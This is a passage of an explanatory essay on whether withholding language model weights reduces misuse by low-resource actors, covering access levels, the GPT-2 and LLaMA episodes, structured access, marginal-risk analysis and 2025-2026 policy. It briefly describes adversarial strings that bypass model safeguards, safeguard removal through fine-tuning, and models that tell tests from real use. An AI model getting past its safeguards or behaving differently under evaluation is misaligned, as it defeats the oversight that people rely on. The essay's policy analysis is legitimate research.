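# Access to closed language models and their misuse by low-resource actors

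## Levels of access and the actors they are meant to stop

A company that trains a language model can publish it as a file for anyone to download, or keep the file on its own servers and let the public use the model through a web page or a programming interface. Companies keep the file private for several reasons, including revenue. Since 2019 they have also cited the risk of misuse, at first for fake news, spam and impersonation, and later for fraud, hacking and help with biological weapons. Researchers disagree about how much misuse a private file prevents. They disagree most about people with little money and little skill, since any barrier ought to stop them first.

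### What a developer can keep private

A language model is a program that takes some text and estimates how likely each possible next word is. Software picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the program again, building a reply piece by piece. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words, and 100 tokens make about 70 English words. The estimates come from training. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, trained its model GPT-2 on 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the training objective as predicting the next word, given all the words before it.

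Training a language model produces a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that contain everything the model has learned. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, whether or not the public can use the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

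People use a language model by sending it a prompt, the text it responds to. They can type prompts into a chat page or have their own software send them through an API (application programming interface), thousands at a time if the provider allows it. A deeper level of access is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. OpenAI gave the example of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. It could write new reviews for a given star rating and product category, which would clearly be useful to someone selling fake reviews.

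### Four levels of access

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Beyond Release* (2025) that publishing a model's weights and giving people access to it are separate things. A developer can publish a model so large that few people can run it, or keep the weights private while letting anyone who can type use the model. They collected the prices in the table below in early 2025 for four leading models, two open-weight and two closed.

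| Level | What the user can do | What the provider can see, refuse or revoke | Money and skill the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page | Type prompts and read replies | Sees prompts and replies; can filter both, change the model or close the account | Often free up to a limit; no technical skill |
| API | Send prompts from software, in bulk, and build other products on the model | Sees the same traffic; can also vet customers, cap volume and cut off access | Roughly $0.27 to $10 per million tokens sent and $1.10 to $30 per million received; basic programming |
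| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model further on examples of their own, then use the result through the API | Receives the training examples as well as the traffic; can reject the examples or switch off the altered model | The cost of training on top of API prices; a set of examples and some idea of how to prepare it |
| Downloadable weights | Run the model without limits, fine-tune it freely, keep the same version for good | Sees nothing when the model runs on the user's own machine; cannot recall the file | A personal computer for small models, $200,000 or more in chips for the largest; skill to set up and maintain them |

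A hosted model runs on a provider's servers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists components that may be added to the model's weights: hidden instructions that the provider puts ahead of the user's prompt, filters, web search, and other parts that outsiders cannot inspect. The provider can change any of these without notice or retire the model altogether. Michaelov and colleagues count this against closed models because scientists cannot repeat an experiment on a system that has changed. For preventing misuse, this control is the main attraction of closed models. A provider that learns of a new trick can try to block it for every user at once, which it could not do if users ran their own downloaded copies.

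OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) lists some of the tools: reviews of what customers plan to build, token quotas, and limits on the rate of requests. OpenAI also capped the length of generated text at first, because it expected propagandists to want long misleading articles, but a pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on violations of its rules.

Companies can still control some use of models with downloadable weights. Because hardware is expensive, many users of open-weight models rent machines from a cloud company or pay a hosting firm by the token, as they would pay the developer of a closed model. In both cases, the company can close their account. Only a model on the user's own hardware runs unobserved, and the cost of that hardware depends heavily on the model's size. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the chips for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese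 open-weight model, cost $256,000, excluding servers and electricity. A model with 8 billion parameters that was distilled from a bigger DeepSeek model, meaning it was trained on that model's outputs, runs on a personal computer.

The provider has the most control over the chat page, which is also the easiest form of access for a person with no money or training to use. A closed model is often the easiest model to access. Solaiman and colleagues list this ease of access as a risk of good interfaces in general, and note that people got malicious code out of the early chat pages of ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

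### Low-resource actors

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, sorts malicious actors into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier is people with little of either, who may have an ideological motive or may just be curious about what they can do. The middle tier is people with moderate programming skills who are willing to build a malicious product, such as a web spam tool. The highest tier is advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with a long-term agenda, such as state-sponsored groups.

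A low-resource actor is a person or small group with little money, computing power or technical skill. This definition covers the whole lowest tier and part of the middle one, since a competent programmer may have only an old laptop and no budget.

Unskilled people can still do harm. Internet trolls needed only a Twitter account to feed offensive phrases to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, until it produced offensive tweets of its own and Microsoft withdrew it. Amateurs like these can realistically use little more than a chat page, whereas a programmer can write software that uses an API or run a small open-weight model at home. State-backed groups can buy the hardware to run a large model. OpenAI conceded in 2019 that such groups were hard to observe and that it could not devote significant resources to fighting them.

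### How far an operation spreads

An attempt to misuse a model for disinformation can fall far short of causing harm. An influence operation is a deceptive, coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether it changed any minds, and often do not know what it was trying to achieve. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, proposes a six-category scale based on how far the material travels from where the operators planted it, which is easier to observe.

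1. The material stays within one community on one platform. In 2017 an operation against Polish protesters produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and fell back to zero within a couple of hours.
2. It spreads between communities on one platform, or sits on several platforms without spreading on any. Spamouflage Dragon, a spam network that favoured the Chinese government, posted on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter and drew reactions only from its own accounts.
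3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms. The QAnon conspiracy theory was at this stage before the mainstream media reported on it.
4. Mainstream media carry it. Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations, which an Iranian operation had planted on a fake website.
5. A celebrity or politician repeats it. The actor Woody Harrelson shared on Instagram the false claim that 5G phone networks might be making COVID-19 worse.
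6. It brings about a change of policy or some other concrete action, or it contains a call for violence. In 2016 the leak of emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from the Democratic National Committee led the committee's chair to resign.

A category describes only an operation's potential impact at one moment, and operations can later move to a higher or lower category. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation in St Petersburg, secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring firearms. Nimmo puts this in Category Six, although fewer than a dozen people came to one rally, about 60 came to the other, and nobody was harmed.

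An operation can reach the scale's lowest two categories with cheap text alone. To go higher, it needs other people, whether ordinary users, journalists or celebrities, to spread its material. Spamouflage Dragon ran hundreds of accounts without achieving this. A low category doesn't prove that an operation failed, however. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) points out that the scale suits operations that want to go viral but fits poorly those that work by building relationships inside a community. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported an operation of the second kind in April 2025.

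### From GPT-2 to LLaMA

The argument over access began with GPT-2, a model that would now look weak. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, for fear that people would use it to generate misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. GPT-2 could write a coherent page, though it usually took a few tries, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, at once, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It called this staged release, and the pauses were meant to give people time to see each model's effects.

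OpenAI acknowledged at the outset that some researchers could reproduce the model, and students soon did. One student, in Munich, decided not to publish the copy. A group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it was feasible.

Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little understanding of machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussions to press coverage, and they had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found a handful of explicit plans for misuse, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. It concluded that the threat from lower-tier actors was less immediate than it had thought. When it released the full model, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

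Public forums show only what amateurs say openly. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that criminals and states could have been using GPT-2 unobserved, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with it. A propagandist with some skill could use the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and got consistent propaganda for each. But it was difficult to get a steady supply of convincing messages from the model without close human supervision, and that probably held amateurs back more than anything OpenAI did with the weights.

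Solaiman and colleagues pointed out that this difficulty gave somebody a reason to build a public API for producing text at scale, and that an easy interface can let people cause harm they could not otherwise manage. They compared such an interface to an app for making deepfakes and to a ready-made tool for knocking websites offline.

From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API and not as a download. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and a company can respond to misuse of a service in ways that it cannot once the weights are released. Customers had to request access, and OpenAI reviewed each product before it could go live, asking among other things how open-ended it was and who would use it. OpenAI would end access for customers who used the API for spam, harassment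 or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). It offered fine-tuning on a customer's own examples from the start.

By March 2022, OpenAI had ended the waiting list for GPT-3, saying it was more confident that it could detect misuse. It had by then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for purposes well beyond influence operations, including spam for dubious medical products. OpenAI had moved from choosing its customers to monitoring them, which is a weaker form of control and depends on how well the monitoring works.

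Meta tried an intermediate level of access in February 2023, offering the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers, case by case, under a noncommercial licence. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time that a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one copy went offline, but the weights were already on BitTorrent, where users pass files directly to one another and there is no central copy to delete. By 8 March the leak had started a public debate over open and closed research, which Guzman (2023) covered for Fortune in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*.

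*The LLaMA is out of the bag*, an essay from the same month, was sceptical of the alarm. LLaMA was now the most capable publicly available model, but models only slightly weaker had been around for years, and the essay reported no known documented malicious use of them outside a research study. It proposed rethinking the risk if there were still no such reports after the next few months.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), were more worried. In a letter to Meta that June, they described asking ChatGPT and LLaMA to write a note from a supposed son who needs money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. This is weak evidence of danger because any con artist can write that note unaided, and it doesn't establish the marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already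 do. The senators' better argument was that, although people had misused ChatGPT too, its developer could update it, whereas a model like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

### Late 2026

Strong models no longer have to be leaked, because developers publish them on purpose. The best of these trail the best closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337, and Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323. Amazon had released Ergo two days earlier for customers who want to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data (Amazon, 2026).

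The size of the gap depends on the task. In Amazon's comparison, Ergo scored 20.5 on a set of very long tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Ergo scored 86.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 89.0, both ahead of Fable's 84.4. Writing a scam letter or a batch of political posts is presumably more like the second test than the first.

Few people could run the leading open-weight model at home, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 22 of the chips that Solaiman and colleagues priced at $32,000 each in 2025, for a total of about $700,000. Heavier compression would lower the bill, but not to anywhere near a household budget. Paying by the token is much cheaper. Amazon's cloud service charges $1 per million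 tokens sent to its open-weight model Ergo and $3 per million received, according to *亚马逊发布开放权重 AI 模型 Ergo，比 Kimi K3.1 Pro 更快更便宜* (杨, 2026), so $3 buys roughly 700,000 words of output. But the model then runs on Amazon's servers, and Amazon can close the buyer's account. The alternative for a person with little money is to run a much smaller model on their own machine, where nobody monitors how they use it.

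## The case for withholding weights

Most people who want developers to keep weights private would still let the public use the models. They favour what Shevlane (2022) named "structured access", in which the developer lets people use the model remotely but withholds whatever they would need to copy or alter it. OpenAI's API for GPT-3 was an early example.

Structured access depends on two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. They can be software, such as a filter on the model's output, or procedures. A developer that doesn't want its model diagnosing illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or simply turn away customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building their own copy.

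Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same protection by publishing only part of a model. Someone who holds medical records can share some facts and withhold others, but weights are more like a weapon blueprint, which gives a reader either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. Researchers at Microsoft, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, published the model without the code needed to get text out of it. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could use the whole chatbot, while everyone else couldn't use it at all. A laboratory that prints DNA to order has more control because it keeps the printer and can screen each order for anything that might go into a bioweapon.

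### The argument and its premises

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that open release has so far done more good than harm for most AI development. They worry about later models that could help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and list mass disinformation among the lesser dangers that might become extreme.

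1. A company that hosts a model can refuse requests, keep logs, investigate customers, ban them and fix weaknesses as it learns of them.
2. A developer cannot recall weights that it has published.
3. People who hold the weights can remove the safeguards.
4. People with little money or skill cannot build a comparable model of their own.

So a developer that publishes its weights gives these people a model they could not have made and loses its means of stopping them from misusing it. All four premises are empirical, and some are much better supported than others.

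A company that hosts a model can refuse requests, log them and ban users, but it is less clear how often it does so in time. OpenAI trusts these controls enough to rely on them for Astra, a model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that this level of ability requires stronger safeguards for release. But the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past models' safeguards about half the time. An amateur would presumably do worse, and failed attempts leave a record that the host can act on.

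Open models can also weaken the safeguards of closed ones. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

Disinformation poses a more basic difficulty because the requests often look innocent. Shevlane reports that OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 allowed keyword extraction and forbade spam, but that OpenAI judged social media posts case by case. A request for twenty short posts against a new tax could come from a campaign volunteer or a troll farm. To tell them apart, a host has to look at the customer's behaviour over time, and providers have uncovered some disinformation operations that way.

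The premise that a developer cannot take back released weights is the hardest to attack. Seger and colleagues write that a release has no "undo" function. They add that people usually want updates to ordinary software, because its flaws could hurt them, whereas a safety update to a model often removes something the user could do before. A person who is misusing the model therefore has every reason to keep the old version.

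A developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, even though it was written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. Irreversibility is probably the best argument for withholding, since it doesn't depend on proof that a model is dangerous. People have often discovered what a model can do only after its release, and a developer that is unsure can wait. But waiting deprives everyone who would have used the weights well, and it achieves little if a competitor publishes something similar the next month.

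A company can also leak weights it meant to keep private. Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent, because a model's weights were usually under 256 gigabytes and easy to pass on. Models have since grown, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which takes up about 3 terabytes at one byte per parameter, still fits on a single consumer hard drive.

At present, safeguards mostly don't survive the release of a model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes them as relatively easy to remove. This premise would fail if developers found safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. The best candidate so far is to filter harmful material out of the training text, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to make weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing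 offensive text. It is hard to see how filtering could work against propaganda, because a model that can write a good letter to a newspaper can also write a fake one.

Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill. Seger and colleagues put the knowledge needed for fine-tuning at about the level of a graduate course in machine learning. But amateurs don't need that skill themselves because, as Tse and colleagues note, whoever removes the safeguards can pass the altered copy to many other people.

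**Cost of training a model from scratch.** Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million, and they expected it to rise. The cost of matching an older model falls quickly. They cite estimates of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and $450,000 for an equally powerful model by September 2022. Even the lower figure is more than almost any individual could afford, which supports the premise that people with few resources cannot build such a model from scratch.

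Tse and colleagues argue, however, that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. If they are right, low-resource actors gain little directly when a developer publishes a very large model, and a firm that rents out access to it can still refuse them service. The case for withholding weights is therefore stronger for models that are small enough to run at home and capable enough to be used for harm, and for large models whose hosts do not check their customers.

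### Alternatives to the closed model

Even if all four premises are true, a person who can't build a model may be able to download somebody else's. The argument therefore also needs the premise that no comparable model is available without the same controls. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) stated this condition themselves in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. Their report was a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and a Georgetown University research centre, and drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning.

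They divide an influence operation that uses a language model into four requirements: somebody has to build a model, the propagandists need access to it, they need a way to distribute the text, and an audience has to believe it. Defenders can try to interfere with any of these. To restrict access, a provider could:

- ask customers what they intend to do, and cut them off if they do something else;
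- forbid customers to build products that let strangers type anything they like into the model;
- deal only with trusted companies and research organisations;
- limit how much each customer can generate, or review anyone who sends an unusual number of requests;
- block certain kinds of request, as OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 did with political ones.

Each has drawbacks. A limit on volume would hamper an operation that floods a platform with posts, but might not affect one that needs only a few well-made news articles. Manual reviews and appeals are hard to run. They also put off paying customers, so companies that want to sell access have a strong incentive to skip them.

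Goldstein and colleagues call the result a classic collective action problem. A provider that vets its customers pays for the vetting and loses some business, while propagandists can move to a provider that doesn't vet. Restrictions work only if enough providers adopt them and nobody can download a model that is just as capable and convenient. Industry norms or government regulation might get enough companies that host models to adopt restrictions, but wouldn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

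By late 2026 the condition no longer holds for ordinary professional writing, so a propagandist who wants political posts loses little but convenience by switching to an open-weight model. It may still hold for very long tasks, on which Amazon's Ergo trailed far behind, so restrictions may still deny people something they can't easily get elsewhere.

Goldstein and colleagues argue that even when good public models exist, monitoring the use of closed models can deny hostile actors some of the financial benefit of using them, as long as the closed models are significantly better. Their claim is that restrictions raise propagandists' costs, which is much weaker than claiming that restrictions keep propagandists out.

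### Prevention and delay

Seger and colleagues argue that withholding weights buys time for defences. They recommend that developers keep some highly capable models closed "at least initially", and they expect that it may become safe to publish these models later, as safety mechanisms improve and society becomes more resilient. They do not make the stronger claim that withholding weights prevents misuse, which fails for any given use as soon as any developer publishes a model that is good enough.

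Withholding weights can still give defenders time if a competitor releases its own, but the release limits how much. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open models lagged closed ones by less than a year and that the gap was shrinking. If each new generation of models stays closed for some months before open ones catch up, defenders get a head start every time, and a provider can lengthen it by giving vetted defenders access first.

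How much a delay of a few months helps depends on what defenders can do in that time. Seger and colleagues draw on work by Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who ask, among other things, whether a fix exists and how hard it is to spread. Programmers can usually repair a software flaw completely, and automatic updates often deliver the repair. If a closed model finds a flaw in a widely used program, a few months is a long time in which to fix it. Defence looks much harder in biology. The Decoder reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sees a strong imbalance there in favour of the attacker, because a capable model could help to weaponise a virus quickly.

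It is not obvious how defenders against disinformation would use the extra time. The defences that Goldstein and colleagues discuss include media literacy campaigns, proof that an account belongs to a real person, and shared standards for recording where content came from. These would take years, and some need the cooperation of most of the internet. A head start of a few months would help a platform study a new model's output before everyone has the model, which is useful, but much less so than having a patch ready. The modest claim therefore seems strongest for hacking and rather weak for propaganda, which started the argument in 2019.

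### The commercial interest

Companies that sell access to closed models obviously benefit if people believe open ones are dangerous, and OpenAI gave revenue as one of its reasons for not publishing GPT-3. Suspicion that these companies were protecting their business became a public dispute in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, noted that it had never released an open-weight model and that OpenAI and Google had joined the letter only after news coverage focused on their absence.

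In *Our position on open-weights models*, a post on Anthropic's website, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He did maintain that open models can carry a higher risk, because they are very difficult to monitor or apply guardrails to, and impossible to withdraw. But he argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wrote that such a ban would protect AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

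Amodei asked for three other measures, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (Constantin, 2026): keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Whatever the motive, a crackdown on distillation would also spare Anthropic some competition from models trained on its outputs. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but cautioned that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

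Companies that withhold their weights have a financial interest in the case for doing so, which is a reason to check its premises with others. Z.AI publishes its weights, but it still acknowledges in its framework with Concordia AI that a developer that releases a model this way can't reverse the release, monitor how people use the model, or stop them from removing safeguards. Some companies also have a financial interest in open release. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Seger and colleagues point out that a company that publishes a model can build outsiders' improvements into its own products.

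The commercial motive may weaken the controls more than it weakens the argument for them. A company earns money by keeping its weights private, but it also earns money by signing up customers quickly and asking them few questions. To address the worry about corporate power, Shevlane proposed that governments or independent bodies set the rules of access, much as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children. Shevlane also doubted that publishing weights would spread power evenly. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but only the police gain much from having them, because the law lets police make arrests.

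## The case that withholding weights changes little

Few opponents of restrictions claim that a developer can control weights it has published. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) and other companies conceded that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace. They still opposed a ban, arguing that defenders against hackers need models comparable to those attackers use. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted that none of the early signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

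Several academic researchers go further and doubt that keeping weights private prevents much misuse. They make three arguments: people who want to do harm have other tools, an easy chat page reaches more of those people than a downloadable file does, and writing was never the hard part of propaganda. Each argument could be true without the others, but they come from overlapping groups of researchers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, helped write the main works on other tools and on propaganda, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the main papers on other tools and on chat pages.

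### Marginal risk

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) called marginal risk the critical question about open-weight models and found little evidence of it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) turned the question into a six-step framework adapted from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that a release should be judged by the harm it adds, and that for most kinds of misuse nobody has shown the added harm to be large.

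They worked through two examples, neither of them about disinformation. Suppose that four people with one laptop and almost no money want to swing a city referendum, using a few dozen fake local accounts. The six steps might go like this:

1. Identify the threat, including who the actors are and what resources they have. These four want a steady supply of posts and comments, and they can manage a chat page or a small downloaded model.
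2. Establish the existing risk without open-weight models. It is considerable, since people can write posts themselves or copy and paste them. The operation against Polish protesters flooded Twitter two years before GPT-2.
3. List the existing defences. A platform can remove fake accounts whoever or whatever wrote their posts, and other users can ignore them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Compared with writing by hand, a model saves the group many hours. Compared with a closed model on a chat page, a downloaded one adds much less, because the closed model would probably write polite posts against a new tax too. The download mainly gives them privacy from a host that might notice the pattern, and freedom to fine-tune. Compared with the open-weight models already in circulation, a new one adds almost nothing to a short post.
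5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that open models could themselves help to build better disinformation detectors. But if thousands of such groups appeared at once, they might swamp a platform's moderators.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The reasoning above assumes that hosts rarely catch customers this small and that more posts don't bring much more influence.

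The marginal risk of one more open-weight model is low here, mainly because of the comparison chosen in the fourth step. The result might differ for a group that wanted a model to hold long private conversations with hundreds of voters, because such conversations are much harder to supply by hand.

The framework doesn't always favour open release. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people. People could already make these with Photoshop, but an open image model fine-tuned to depict a particular person lets people with no editing skill make them too. Many such models run on a phone or a laptop. For software that searches automatically for security flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.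 The second assumption looks much less likely to hold now that OpenAI has built Astra.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation did not cover existing defences or provide evidence of marginal risk. Seger and colleagues, who argued for withholding weights, also gave no evidence of marginal risk in their treatment of hacking. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. Such a study cannot show by itself that open models have made society less safe.

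### The US government's view

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) applied a similar test. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, wrote the report under an executive order from President Biden. The report counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology (including smaller models), and greater for future open-weight models than for those already released.

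NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether restrictions on open weights were warranted, or to rule out that they would be in the future. It advised the government to gather evidence, monitor how long open models took to match closed ones, and be ready to act. It found that people were already using open models to produce disinformation, but that researchers disagreed about whether this posed a risk distinct from that of closed models.

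NTIA's report excludes models with fewer than 10 billion parameters because the executive order defined its subject as models with at least tens of billions. This gap matters for low-resource actors because the smaller models are the ones a person with little money can run at home. NTIA acknowledged that many of them were highly capable.

Federal policy has since moved from watching open weights to promoting them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House strongly endorsed open models and said they had "geostrategic" value, FedScoop reported. In August 2026 it gave AI companies a framework for testing new models before release. The voluntary framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). American open-weight models are exempt, although the government may review them later if their abilities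 jump.

The sharpest restriction of 2026 applied to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. They were available again on 1 July. A government can give such an order only while a company still controls access, so people who trust the government have a reason to favour hosted models, while those who don't have a reason to favour downloadable ones.

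The American government's enthusiasm for open-weight models does not extend to Chinese ones. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), American officials seemed certain in July 2026 to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face trade restrictions. By mid-October they had not listed any developer of open-weight models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid to remove. The committee's first recommendation was to build an American alternative. Its main worry was dependence on China, which has little to do with whether an amateur can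 misuse a model.

### Objections to the marginal test

NTIA warned that, under its own marginal test, the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, while the total risk keeps growing. Comparing a new model with those of several years ago, as well as with last month's, would address this problem. But withholding a new model still wouldn't remove the risk from models already released.

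Researchers can measure what people do with a model only after its release, and NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive too late. Tse and colleagues accept that the marginal test is useful but argue that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm a model could cause later, since users can fine-tune it and remove its protections. Tests before release have also become less reliable, because the most advanced models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

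The disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence that releasing a model would add to the harm before anyone restricts its release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the burden on developers, with a tiered system in which they may release a model more openly as they demonstrate that it is safe. Who bears the burden probably matters less for propaganda than for biology, where one mistake could be catastrophic, because a country can study a wave of fake posts and respond to it, even if late.

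Some advocates of restriction also argue that substitutes need not always be available. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argued that the US could ban open models that fail a safety assessment, because people would need to download them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. The argument is reasonable for very large models, which few people can run without renting machines, but weak for small ones. Mistral, a French developer, published Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, which a ban on platforms would not cover. A ban might still deter the many low-resource actors who don't know how to use BitTorrent.

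### Easy access for unskilled users

Solaiman and colleagues warn that easy-to-use chat pages also help malicious users, and this warning can be used to argue against keeping weights private. Downloaded weights take skill to set up, and the largest models need expensive hardware, which discourages malicious users too. A cheap hosted model with private weights can therefore reach more unskilled malicious users than an open-weight model that is expensive to run.

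Withholding weights did not prevent several well-known cases of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues report that people have consulted popular chat interfaces when planning terrorist attacks. NTIA lists two incidents from around January 2024: fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, and automated phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The images and the voice both came from closed models. Prominent cases like these aren't a fair sample of all misuse.

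Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which distributes open models and benefits from the idea that closed models are no safer. But the paper's co-authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and the paper presents ease of use as a trade-off for both open and closed models.

The argument holds only if unskilled people prefer the easiest tool, the host's safeguards let a good deal of misuse through, and nobody offers the open-weight model on an equally easy page. The first condition is hard to doubt, but the last often fails. In the comparison by Solaiman and colleagues, outside companies already offered both a chat page and an API for each of the two open-weight models. Free tools also simplify running a model at home. Once weights are public, anyone with moderate skill can build an easy interface without the developer's checks, so amateurs don't need the hardware or skill to run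 the model themselves. The makers of "nudifying" apps have done this with open image models.

Supporters of withholding can also reply that a provider can at least see and block unskilled people who use its chat page. Solaiman and colleagues agree, but add that doing this for millions of people is expensive. Hosts may also have few resources for monitoring in some languages, and filters that refuse innocent requests drive customers away.

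If the argument succeeds, it shows only that, for people who would never download a model, the rules on the chat page matter far more than whether the weights are private. It doesn't show that publishing weights is harmless, because a company can publish its weights and keep its chat page running, which gives people another form of access.

### The distribution bottleneck

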